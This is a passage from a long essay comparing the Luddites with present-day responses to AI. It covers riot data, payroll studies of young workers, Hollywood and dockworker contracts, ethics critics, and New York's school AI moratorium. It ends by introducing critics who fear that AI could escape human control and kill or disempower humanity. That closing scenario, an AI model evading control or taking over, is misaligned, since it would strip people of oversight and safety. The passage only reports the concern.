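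Cheaper cloth did little to make up for the weaver's losses at the time, because poor families spent only a small part of their money on clothing. Wages also don't measure everything he lost. E. P. Thompson stressed that weavers had worked at home with their families and chosen their own hours, and that a man who entered a mill gave this up and lost status. Manchester's population quadrupled between 1801 and 1851 without enough sewers or clean water, so the weaver's children may have earned more than he did in 1820 but lived in less healthy conditions.

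A Luddite could be right about economics and still oppose a machine that would enrich people not yet born. But if he had stopped the machines for good, his grandchildren would have been poorer.

### Did threshing machines cause the riots of 1830?

Threshing machines offer a clearer test than looms of whether lost work led to revolt, because they spread to only some villages. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a farm laborer's winter income. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, added machines listed in agricultural surveys, and compared the results with records of the Swing riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes where they found no machine and 26.1% of those where they found one.

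Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil to estimate the effect of threshing machines on riots, because farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, and villages with machines may have differed in other ways. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers grew less often on heavy clay. Places with heavier soil had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830, although they had been no calmer in earlier years. By this method, each recorded machine led to about 6.5 extra riots.

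That number is too large to take literally, since the average parish had 0.3 riots. Much of it probably comes from machines missing from the newspaper advertisements. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a threshing machine, only 36 had appeared in the advertisements. If the advertisements covered about one machine in nine everywhere, the effect would be closer to 0.7 riots per machine, which is still substantial. The method also assumes that soil affected riots only through the machines. Wheat-growing villages might have had more men out of work in winter for other reasons, though Caprettini and Voth found no link between heavy soil and spending on poor relief or the share of people who worked in farming.

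They also found that the link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns as in those farther away, and stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. These comparisons used a less rigorous method, but the pattern makes sense because a laborer who could find a job in town or keep a cow on the common had less to lose from a threshing machine.

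### AI, jobs and pay so far

The most detailed evidence on AI and jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its data to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) could do or help with.

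They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% below in July 2025. Older workers show no similar gap.

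Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and base pay has hardly moved. The job losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them. Employment has held steady or grown where people use it more as an aid to their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge learned from books and courses, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, than knowledge gained on the job.

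The weavers kept their work, but their pay collapsed while more people kept joining the trade. The pattern with AI has so far been almost the reverse, with people already in the trade safe and the loss falling on those trying to enter it. The knitters tried to keep newcomers out to protect their own pay. Employers who use AI may be protecting today's experienced workers in a similar way, without anyone having demanded it.

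Researchers still dispute whether AI caused the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) accepted that young people in these fields were struggling but called the diagnosis flawed. The most discussed alternative is the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, which made companies more cautious about hiring at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates affect employment in general but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

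The same researchers' summary of the new results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, lists other weaknesses that are harder to dismiss. The gap shrinks when the estimates account for education. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so anything else that hurt young graduates would look like an effect of AI. Some differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP data, which overrepresents big firms and exposed jobs, than in national surveys. Estimates that adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring point in the same direction, but they now vary more with the choice of method. AI probably explains part of the 19%, but nobody can yet say how much.

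*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the US government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates had not jumped compared with earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion.

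Both findings could be true. If a graduate cannot get a job as a programmer and works in a shop instead, employment in the exposed occupations is lower but unemployment is not higher. Household surveys also include far fewer people than payroll records, so they can miss a moderate effect on a small group.

The European evidence looks more like the payroll data. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France study of October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at firms that used AI heavily was not clearly different from that at other firms. Germany's ifo Institute, in *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), also reports that employment has fallen among people starting their careers in exposed occupations but is stable overall.

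There is less evidence of lower pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 for the investment firm Apollo. They estimate that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in the occupations that use AI most, but they found no detectable effect on jobs. The loss was largest for the lowest-paid workers and not significant for the highest-paid. But pay for the lowest-paid workers had risen unusually fast just after the pandemic, so part of this slowdown may have been a return to normal.

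### Why AI could break the pattern

Workers recovered from earlier machines because each machine could do only a few things. A power loom could weave, but it could not keep accounts or repair a locomotive. When a machine took over one task, people moved to others, including new tasks that technology had created and that usually required a person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues credit "the generality of human capability" for the continued employment and rising wages that followed earlier inventions.

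AI that could do most tasks would remove that advantage. If it could learn new tasks as quickly and cheaply as people can, new tasks would no longer restore demand for labor. In the example above, workers began with 80% of the tasks. If machines left them with 8%, output would have to grow tenfold just to keep wages where they were.

Ricardo welcomed machinery partly because it "cannot be worked without the assistance of men" and people had to build it, so capital invested at home would always employ somebody. But he recognized in a private letter of 1821, which Acemoglu and Johnson quote, that if machinery could do all the work that people did, "there would be no demand for labor." AI that could operate, repair and help design other machines would weaken his argument that machinery needs people.

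Even if AI were better than people at everything, people would still have work as long as there was not enough AI to go around. Employers would use the AI where its advantage was greatest and leave the rest to people. But wages could still be low. If AI can do an hour of bookkeeping for $2, employers have little reason to pay a person more than that for the same work. The farmer's laborers in Ricardo's second case had a similar problem, because what they could earn depended on what else the farmer could do with their food.

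Other reasons for doubt are more practical. Some people will pay extra for a human nurse, teacher or musician. Physical work may be slower to automate than office work, and firms often take years to reorganize around a new technology. Any of these could give workers time that the weavers did not have, though none guarantees good wages for everyone who needs a job.

The evidence up to mid-2026 fits ordinary displacement, limited to one age group in some occupations. If AI were breaking that pattern, the displacement would probably spread to experienced workers, who have so far escaped it. People who left exposed occupations would have trouble finding work that paid as well, and wages would start to fall even in jobs that AI could not do, as more people competed for them. Companies would also create new kinds of work and assign them to AI from the start.

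If AI were making workers poorer, the national accounts would show output per worker growing faster while labor's share of income fell steeply. It may take a long time to settle the question this way, since historians still disagree about how labor's share changed after 1800. The unemployment rate would not be enough to settle it either, because recessions also raise unemployment, and pay can fall while most workers keep their jobs. Most handloom weavers were still weaving when their pay had fallen by half.

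## Unions and creative workers who bargain over AI

New technology can hurt even workers who keep their jobs, as it did the handloom weavers, and American unions fear AI will do the same. AI dominated much of the discussion at the June 2026 national convention of the AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions, in Minneapolis. In *Resolution 7* (2026), delegates declared that unregulated AI was already threatening jobs, but most of their complaints concerned the jobs that remain. They said employers were using AI to make work worse and less safe, and to subject workers to "Draconian surveillance and automated management".

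### Labor's complaint

Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* reports that speakers at the convention attacked "bossware", software that employers use to monitor staff. Jamie Brown, president of National Nurses United, said the billionaires behind the technology had "every interest in de-skilling and replacing us". Deskilling means splitting skilled work into simpler tasks that an employer can give to lower-paid workers.

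Other unions made similar complaints in 2026. The AFT, which represents teachers and some health workers, objected to systems that "monitor, score and control" its members' work. In AFSCME's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), public employees complained that officials facing budget shortfalls were using AI as an excuse to cut jobs and services. Officials can use that excuse even if the AI works badly.

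The AFL-CIO wants workers to decide "how and whether" employers use AI. "Whether" implies that workers could refuse, but the federation's practical demands are milder. It wants employers to bargain with unions before introducing AI, and companies to involve workers while developing it. It also calls for protective laws in every state and more support for people who lose their jobs. It does not want to stop AI altogether, and some of its leaders oppose a moratorium on data centers, which their members help build.

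### Merchant's case for the comparison

The journalist Brian Merchant argues that this is the Luddites' fight again. "Robots aren't taking our jobs," he wrote in *Blood in the Machine* (2023), a sympathetic history of the Luddites quoted by Portside. "Our bosses are." In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), he says he has talked to hundreds of workers about AI. Translators told him that they now check AI output instead of translating, and that managers use this to justify lower pay. Illustrators have lost much of their work for companies' internal documents, where a mediocre picture will do. Managers can also use the threat of AI to discourage workers from asking for a raise or organizing a union.

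He compares AI with the wide frame, which he thinks mattered because of how hosiers used it, not because it was a great technical advance.

The comparison fits the knitters well, since they also objected to low pay, poor quality and cheaper labor. But Merchant makes the Luddites sound more comfortable than many were, saying that they had "nice lives" working at home and were fighting the factory more than the machinery. Many Nottinghamshire knitters were badly paid and had no factory to fight, while the croppers did want to get rid of a machine. The newsletter *Another Way* points out that artisans' power had depended on their knowledge, and that new machines let fewer and less skilled men do the work. A shearing frame would have weakened a cropper's position even if his employer was generous.

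Blaming bosses also ignores the competition they face. A translation agency that kept paying its old rates could lose customers to one that did not, just as hosiers who cut prices undersold those who paid their workers in full. Merchant's partial answer is that investors distort the market by letting technology companies run for years without making a profit. Ending that distortion would help translators only if AI then became more expensive than they are.

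He acknowledges that his evidence comes from people who chose to tell him their stories. Base pay has hardly moved in the payroll data discussed above, but payroll records are a poor guide to freelancers, who do much of the creative work he describes. He makes a stronger case for his remedy, a "third road" between accepting whatever employers do and rejecting the technology. It would give workers a real say in how employers introduce AI. Hollywood unions have now negotiated two rounds of contracts on this principle.

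### The writers' contract

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) was on strike for 148 days in 2023. Its magazine, Written By, describes AI as one factor in the strike, which came when studios were already "piling more work onto fewer writers". Pay and streaming royalties were also in dispute. The two sides settled that September, ten months after ChatGPT's release.

Under the contract, AI could not count as a writer. Studios could not treat AI-written text as source material either, which mattered because writers can earn less for adapting existing material than for an original script. Writers could use AI if the studio agreed, but the studio could not make them use it. Studios had to tell writers if any material they gave them included AI text. They also agreed to meet the union at least twice a year, on request, to discuss how they were using AI.

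Showbiz411's *A.I. Banned* reprinted the writers' union's summary of its contract under a misleading headline. Studios could still use AI to develop films, and the contract's twice-yearly meetings would have had little purpose if they couldn't. The contract mainly protected writers' credit and pay.

The writers' 2026 contract keeps these rules until May 2030. According to the WGA's summary, the negotiations focused largely on the union's health fund, and the only new AI terms concern licensing scripts to train AI. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary "fairly light" on AI, which seems accurate.

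### The actors' contract

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Its contract that year set rules for digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a real performer's voice or appearance. It also dealt with synthetics, which are AI-generated performers not recognizable as any real person. The new contract, which runs until June 2030, changed much more for actors than the writers' contract did for writers. The comparison below draws on the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

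| Issue | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from ordinary footage, without scanning the actor | Not covered explicitly | Same protections as a replica made from a scan |
| Altering a performance | No new consent if the change fits what was "scripted" | Only a script that the actor had received by the last day of performing the scene counts |
| Using a replica that the studio did not make | Consent required, pay negotiable | Consent, at least the minimum daily rate, and residuals (payments for reuse) where a live performance would earn them |
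| Dubbing into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed if filming starts in July 2027 or later |
| Using a synthetic in a human role | Notice to the union, then bargaining | The synthetic must also add "significant additional value", and the union can seek damages |

Most of these changes close gaps in the earlier contract. Under the old wording, for instance, a studio might have written a new script after filming and claimed that its alterations matched what was "scripted".

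The 2026 contract also bars studios from using an actor's replica during a strike if the use requires the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work. A replica could undermine a strike even more effectively than James Nasmyth's self-acting tools, since it would look and sound like the person on strike. The rule does not stop studios from making alterations that never required consent.

Synthetics were the hardest issue. In 2025 the publicity around Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", alarmed many performers. People expected the union to ask for what became known as the "Tilly Tax", which would require a producer who used a synthetic to pay a union fund what a human would have earned in the role. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, studio sources said this was out of the question while the use of synthetics remained hypothetical. The two sides settled on a test of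 "significant additional value" but did not define it.

Suppose a human performer would cost $10,000 for a role and a synthetic one $1,000. The tax would raise the cost of the synthetic performer to $11,000, leaving a producer no financial reason to use it. Under the actual contract, the producer saves $9,000 unless the union wins damages. If an arbitrator would award $20,000, using the synthetic performer costs more on average than hiring the human once the union's chance of winning exceeds 45%. Legal fees and delays would lower that threshold.

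The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, argues that this uncertainty will itself deter studios. He expects each dispute to take about a month, which would disrupt filming schedules. Producers must also show that a synthetic performer would do more than a replica of a real actor, who would have to consent and be paid. This requirement is a useful barrier, but its strength depends on how arbitrators interpret a vague phrase. Their first few rulings will probably matter more than the contract's promise to favor human performers. Members approved the deal with 91.4% of the vote, according to Screen Daily.

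### Consent and payment for training

Creative workers have one grievance that the Luddites did not, because companies train AI models on the workers' own scripts, books, pictures and recordings. At the convention, SAG-AFTRA told other unions that workers everywhere could find themselves training systems that might replace or undercut them, according to *SAG-AFTRA 'On The Threat Of AI In The Workplace'* (2026). The AFL-CIO's resolution condemns training on copyrighted material "without consent or compensation".

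The 2026 Hollywood contracts give the unions very little control over the use of their members' work to train AI. Under the writers' contract (WGA, 2026), a studio that sells a license to train AI on writers' scripts must notify the union and, on request, meet to discuss the license, "including remuneration, if any". This applies only when an unaffiliated company pays the studio and the license is for training a commercial AI system open to the public. A studio can train its own private system without giving notice under this clause. The actors' contract has similar terms. Neither contract lets the union veto a license or guarantees its members any of the money.

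The contracts also do not bind AI companies that use scripts without a license. Studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission, so they are better placed to sue than the writers are. The WGA has urged the studios to "come off the sidelines".

Book authors more often keep their copyright, and some have sued on their own behalf. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, which does not require permission. Authors therefore won payment for the piracy, but the case did not establish a general right to refuse the use of their books for training.

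### Cranes and hospitals

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts have won much stricter limits on machines, though the machines are mostly cranes and the dispute is older than today's AI. The International Longshoremen's Association struck for three days in October 2024 and reached an agreement on automation the following January. According to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, employers cannot install equipment that is "devoid of human interaction". Other new technology requires the union's agreement or, failing that, an arbitrator's decision.

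Semi-automated cranes are still allowed. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, one worker can oversee several of them by video. Employers promised to add one job for each such crane, including those already in use, but the cranes still require fewer workers than older ones did. The union also restored full payment of the "container royalty", which dates from 1960. Shippers pay it on each ton of cargo to compensate dockworkers for the jobs lost when standard containers replaced loose cargo. The royalty gives workers a continuing share of the technology's savings, which the knitters and croppers never obtained.

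In January 2026 about 15,000 nurses went on strike in New York City. The strike lasted 41 days, and the new contracts cover more than 20,000 nurses at 12 hospitals, according to their union, NYSNA. The contracts are the union's first to include safeguards against AI. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) says these protect nurses from losing their jobs to AI, while National Nurses United's *New York City nurses win after largest nurse strike in city history* lists a broader demand to protect "nursing practice".

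The broader demand resembles the lace workers' complaint about single-press lace, because a patient may not know that software has overridden an experienced nurse's judgment. The nurses have an interest in continuing to make these decisions, but patients may benefit too.

### How close the match is

The first of the four questions is what people stand to lose, and the answers vary as widely as they did in 1812. A translator who is paid less to check AI output is in much the same position as a stockinger asked to make cut-ups. Actors who play small parts have more reason to fear synthetic performers, which could replace them entirely, as the shearing frame threatened to replace the croppers.

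Both groups also asked for minimum pay and defended the quality of their work. The knitters tried to keep out colts, workers who had not served a full apprenticeship. The AFL-CIO wants more union apprenticeships, but today's unions have mostly tried to control what work employers may give to machines. Surveillance is a newer grievance, because a hosier could count a knitter's finished stockings but could not watch him at his frame all day.

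Most of these unions would accept AI on some terms, so they aren't technophobic. A few of their demands are closer to the croppers' position. The Teamsters want a safety driver in every robotaxi, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*, and paying that driver would remove much of the reason for using a robotaxi. The AFL-CIO also supports bans on electronic shelf labels, which let shops change prices remotely. Its reasons are higher grocery prices and the threat to union jobs, according to the North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention*.

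Modern unions differ from the Luddites most in their power. They can strike legally, collect dues, campaign in elections, take an employer to arbitration, and promise that their members will return to work.

That power varies with the kind of work. Dockworkers' top hourly pay will rise from $39 to $63 over six years (Fortune, 2025), or about 8% a year. Most of the writers' minimum rates will rise by about 11% over four years, or less than 3% a year. Other factors affect pay, but a port is hard to bypass, while a studio can film in another country. The AFL-CIO is asking for federal tax credits to bring film and television work back to the United States. Many of the translators and illustrators in Merchant's account work freelance and have no union contract.

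The Hollywood contracts are much easier to enforce than the hosiers' agreements of 1811, but only against companies that have signed them. A company that hasn't signed could make films with synthetic performers and sell them for less. The contracts also run until 2030, which is a long time given that AI barely figured in these negotiations before 2023.

### Who pays for the protection

Critics can object that such contracts protect people who already have good jobs at the expense of everyone else, as they do about the Luddites. If a port must employ an unneeded worker for each crane, shippers will try to pass on the cost, and customers far poorer than a dockworker may pay it. Jon Bateman, who interviewed Merchant, raised similar problems with translation and taxis. A cheap translation device would help many people who could never hire an interpreter, and many passengers preferred Uber to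 the licensed taxis it undercut.

Merchant replied that he welcomes AI where it creates a new market, such as translating menus for tourists. Where it competes with existing workers, he thought there should be some mixture of the two, but admitted, "I don't have the answer."

The unions can defend some of their demands better than others. Rules on consent and pay do not shut anyone out of acting, and SAG-AFTRA's replica protections cover background actors as well as stars. The AFL-CIO also wants laws that would protect non-union workers. Those laws would still raise some prices for consumers, as a minimum wage can.

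Newcomers are harder for a contract to protect, because so far AI appears to have reduced hiring more than it has caused layoffs. A contract that only prevents layoffs would not help a graduate who is never hired. The dockworkers' rule does more for newcomers because it ties the extra job to the crane, so when the worker who holds it retires, the port must hire someone else.

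## AI ethics critics

AI ethics critics, most of them researchers and campaigners, have taken up the complaints of people who, unlike workers with a union contract, have nothing to bargain with when AI affects them. Examples include a benefits claimant whose case a computer has rejected and a pedestrian whose face the police have matched to a photograph. These critics are concerned with the harm AI does now, and many have little patience with warnings of human extinction. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, considers such warnings unsubstantiated.

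### Bias, power and inevitability

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru co-wrote a 2018 study that found racial and gender bias in facial recognition software, according to Fortune (2022). In 2021 she, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues published a paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without understanding them. Bender recalls in *Stochastic Parrots* (2026) that Google turned the paper into an enormous news story by firing her co-authors. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

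Better engineering can reduce bias. Suppose a camera system scans 10,000 people from each of two groups and wrongly matches 10 from one group and 100 from the other to a police watchlist. An improved system might wrongly match one person from each group. The discrimination would be gone, but the police would have a much better tool for tracking people, and nobody in either group would have agreed to it.

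For this reason, many of these critics care more about who controls AI than about how accurate it is. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) argues that whether ChatGPT is useful matters less than whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, and that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us". Banks, employers and courts were using automated decisions long before chatbots, and the people affected often could not see how the decisions were made or get mistakes corrected. But *Artificial Power* goes too far in saying that AI "consistently" makes ordinary people's lives worse, since more than a billion people now use AI, many of them by choice.

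The same critics object to companies describing AI's present course as inevitable, because this hides the decisions behind it. Gebru gives an example in an interview with the AI Now Institute. Meta announced a single model that would translate two hundred languages, fifty-five of them African. Some potential investors then told small African language companies that Gebru works with to close, saying Meta had solved the problem. If enough investors believe such an announcement, the alternatives run out of money and the giant model becomes the only choice.

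Gebru prefers small tools built for particular jobs. She admires Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand organization that builds language tools to help revive Māori and refused to license its data to an American company. DAIR is building its own computer cluster for $400,000 to replace cloud services that would cost almost $2 million a year. At those prices, the cluster would pay for itself in under three months, not counting electricity and staff. She said in Duran's podcast interview *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026) that AI data centers aren't really necessary. That may be true for the tools she wants, but nobody has built the most capable models without them.

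### Data workers

AI models depend on people who label images, transcribe speech and remove violent material. Gebru has described about two hundred moderators near Nairobi who watched violent videos for a Meta subcontractor, some for as little as $1.50 an hour, according to Stanford HAI.

Joan Kinyua, founding president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told the AI Now Institute in 2026 that some people worked eighteen hours a day, and that a worker who went unpaid for a month had nobody to complain to. Her testimony doesn't show how common such treatment is. She also said that a recent Kenyan law lets workers sue the outsourcing firm that hired them but not the technology company whose work they do. A stockinger knew which hosier had cut his price, but Kinyua says she does not know who she is working for, and one of her demands is to find out.

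She also demands normal hours, fair pay and an end to companies closing workers' accounts arbitrarily, all of which would have been familiar demands in Nottingham in 1811. She wants medical cover, holidays and a say in what the technology is for as well. The law has not helped, so her association names companies publicly, which she says works because they dislike bad publicity. It also cooperates with drivers, couriers and content moderators, and with gig workers abroad.

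Kinyua does not ask companies to stop building AI. She thinks it may be the biggest employer of young people in Kenya, where many graduates have no other job. Her members could lose their income if a boycott shrank the industry, so critics in American universities and data workers in Nairobi may not want the same thing.

### Refusal

Refusal means first asking whether anyone should build or buy an AI system at all, and being prepared to say no. Most proposals for regulating AI are instead meant to make a system safer, on the assumption that somebody will build it.

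Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, set out the idea in their book *The AI Con* (2025). In *Taking on the AI Con*, an interview with Hendrix (2025), Bender explained that she judges a particular system by first asking what it takes in, what it puts out, and whether anyone could sensibly get from one to the other. A recording of speech contains enough information to produce a transcript, but a photograph of a face does not contain enough to show whether someone is a criminal, because criminality is a social category. No amount of data would fix that system, so the right response is to refuse it.

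A system that passes this test can still fail the later ones. Bender asks whose labor went into it, whether anyone has tested it for the intended use, who benefits, who may be harmed, and what those people can do about it. She thinks a lack of answers is a strong reason to say no.

According to Mulvihill's (2026) review of the book's last chapter in *CBR*, putting this into law would mean enforcing existing rules against AI companies, banning some uses outright, and making companies prove that their products are not harmful. The last requirement is the most radical, because a company can now usually sell a chatbot until someone shows that it does harm. Under Bender and Hanna's rule, the company would have to prove the chatbot harmless first. This might delay a useful product for years, since harmlessness is hard to prove for a general-purpose tool.

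Bender and Hanna cite the Luddites as one of their models, along with Black and Indigenous resistance and feminist organizing. They also encourage readers to make fun of friends who post AI-generated art. This is much milder than digging up a neighbor's potatoes, as some Luddites did, but it also targets people with little control over the industry.

Bender's position may have hardened since. In August, Bender (2026) urged people to leave the "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" for firm resistance to AI. A writer at AI Humanist (2026), who is grateful for her work, replied that a tenured professor can safely refuse, while most workers have to do what their boss tells them. Bender and Hanna do limit their call to people "in a position to resist", but that leaves out many of those with the most to lose.

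### New York's classrooms

Refusing a technology works best when those refusing are also the customer, as parents and teachers in New York City were in 2026. Their petition to the mayor, Haimson's *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, asked that public schools stop using generative AI, which produces text, images and other material, with students for two years and sign no new contracts for products containing it. The petitioners said that the technology weakened children's thinking, gave biased feedback, collected private data such as recordings of children's voices, used too much energy, and took money that could have gone toward smaller classes.

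Their evidence was uneven. They cited a RAND Corporation report that found no gains in teaching or learning, which is a fair reason not to spend public money. They also cited an MIT study in which students who wrote an essay with AI showed less brain activity, but less effort on one essay does not prove lasting harm.

The city's draft guidance in March left most decisions about student use to individual teachers. On April 16 campaigners rallied at City Hall and delivered nearly 2,000 signatures, according to Class Size Matters' *Parents, Teachers, Students and Advocates Rally at City Hall* (2026). Their coalition included privacy and climate groups and teachers from a caucus of the city's teachers' union. An eight-year-old asked why the mayor, who says he doesn't use AI himself, was trying to make her and her friends use it. The child advocacy group Fairplay went further, as Fortune (2026)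 first reported, and called for a five-year halt across the United States and Canada, with a permanent ban on any product that failed safety tests during that time.

By June, 29 of the 51 City Council members had signed a letter calling for a pause (GovTech, *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption*, 2026). The schools chancellor admitted that the draft had "missed the mark", and the district paused software purchases over the summer.

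On September 2, Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a one-year moratorium on student use of AI through eighth grade, covering nearly 600,000 children, or two-thirds of the school system's students. He rejected the industry's view that AI in early education was "inevitable" (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). The policy has exceptions for disabled students and those learning English, among others, and up to 50,000 high school students can use five approved tools for limited periods. *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026) adds that teachers may plan lessons with AI but may not use it to grade work or to counsel a student in crisis, and that the schools had dropped more than 38 programs or switched off their AI features.

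The campaigners had asked for a two-year moratorium and got one year, and most had wanted it to cover high schools. Still, Hidalgo's verdict that "Parents forced this" is convincing, because the city replaced a permissive draft with a strict policy after six months of protest. On the same day, Los Angeles announced a one-year halt for all of its roughly 378,000 students, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026).

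The victory could be brief. Both districts had banned ChatGPT around the start of 2023, but New York's chancellor was ready to "embrace" it by that May. A new body will study the moratorium and recommend what happens next, and the president of Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology companies, says she will serve on it. The rules also apply only to schools and, as Hidalgo points out, leave the city free to use automated systems in benefits, housing, policing and hiring.

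### Speaking for other people

The critics resemble the Luddites most in asking who gains from a machine and who decides how to use it. In Northeastern Global News' *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?* (2026), the sociologist Steven Vallas draws the lesson from the Luddites that technologies develop best when they incorporate workers' knowledge and interests, and that imposing large changes without democratic channels leads to violent conflict.

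Their demands are also selective. Bender accepts automatic transcription and Gebru wants to build language tools, so neither opposes technology in general. On general-purpose chatbots, they are closer to the croppers. Gebru asks, "Why do we need chatbots?" She does not want a cheaper or greener ChatGPT, and she probably would not accept a general-purpose chatbot on any terms.

AI ethics critics resemble the Luddites least in what they stand to lose. A knitter who broke a wide frame was trying to protect his own earnings, whereas a researcher who opposes automated welfare decisions usually does not depend on welfare. Critics can still lose their jobs, as Gebru's departure from Google shows. But in this respect many of them are more like Lord Byron, who spoke for the knitters in Parliament, than like the knitters themselves. People who speak for others can also misjudge those people's priorities,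 as the Basford delegate thought the knitters' representatives in London had. A data worker who wants better pay might feel the same about a campaign to shut down the product she works on.

Researchers also have little power to halt production. They can publish, testify and embarrass a company, but the models would keep running even if every researcher stopped work. Data workers could do more damage by striking, but Hanna told Hendrix that their organizations are small and that organizing across countries with different labor laws is very hard. The New York parents succeeded partly because they could vote against the mayor and the city was paying for the software. The moratorium stopped AI companies from selling to some classrooms, but it didn't stop them from building anything.

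### The charge of underrating AI

Critics of Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* say it describes a technology that no longer exists. In *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile reviewer writes that the book's account of AI would have been accurate enough in 2020, and notes that Bender and Hanna admit to not using the tools they discuss.

The charge is largely right about capability. In late 2026 the strongest models often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Whether they understand what they write is a separate question, because an employer can replace a programmer with a system that understands nothing as long as its code works. Bender and Hanna can study the harm chatbots do without using them, but anyone who claims that AI cannot do something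 needs to check that claim against current systems.

Some of the group's arguments therefore look weak. Scroll.in sums up Bender and Hanna's answer to whether AI will replace all our jobs as "LOL". Hanna told Hendrix that AI would not take people's jobs but would make them "shittier". She cited a Danish survey of about 25,000 workers that, by her account, found almost no gain in productivity, but those workers were using much weaker tools than today's. The payroll data discussed earlier support her claim for most workers, but probably not for young people in the occupations most exposed to AI.

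*Artificial Power* said in 2025 that AI had no profitable uses and that none were "even on the horizon". AI companies have since found customers who pay tens of billions of dollars a year, though OpenAI still loses money. The prediction that the bubble will burst could still come true, but basing policy on it would be unwise.

Other arguments do not need AI to be weak, as the authors recognized when they said that their case held "whether or not the technology even works well". Several change form as AI improves:

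| Issue | If AI works badly | If AI works well |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Police stop the wrong people, and some groups more than others | Police can follow almost anyone |
| Schools | Children learn its mistakes | Children let it do their thinking |
| Jobs | Workers spend their time correcting it | Employers need fewer workers |
| Company power | The public may pay for a failed investment | A few companies control something everyone needs |
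| Data work | Companies underpay the people who train it | Companies underpay them, then may stop needing them |

A better AI tutor could overturn the RAND finding that AI brings no gains in learning, and a campaign based on that finding would lose its justification. Bender's argument about homework would still hold. She says teachers assign essays because writing them teaches students to think, not because the world is short of student essays. An AI that writes excellent essays makes it more tempting to skip the writing.

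*Contra Literacy-Laundering* (Ray and Guest, 2026) similarly argues that critics should stop disputing whether language models work and ask in what sense they work, and who loses by it. This is a stronger position than *The AI Con*'s, but it makes persuasion harder, because it is easier to persuade a school or a hospital to refuse a product that fails than one that works. An essay on refusal published by Writing About Our Generation also takes the harder approach. It asks whether we want AI producing our journalism and art, then adds, "Even if it can?"

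## Critics who fear catastrophe from AI

Some critics think AI could escape human control and kill or disempower humanity, and they worry more as AI improves. Their main fear is superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the starkest case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Soares is its president, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Lawfare quotes their claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die."

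### The argument in four steps

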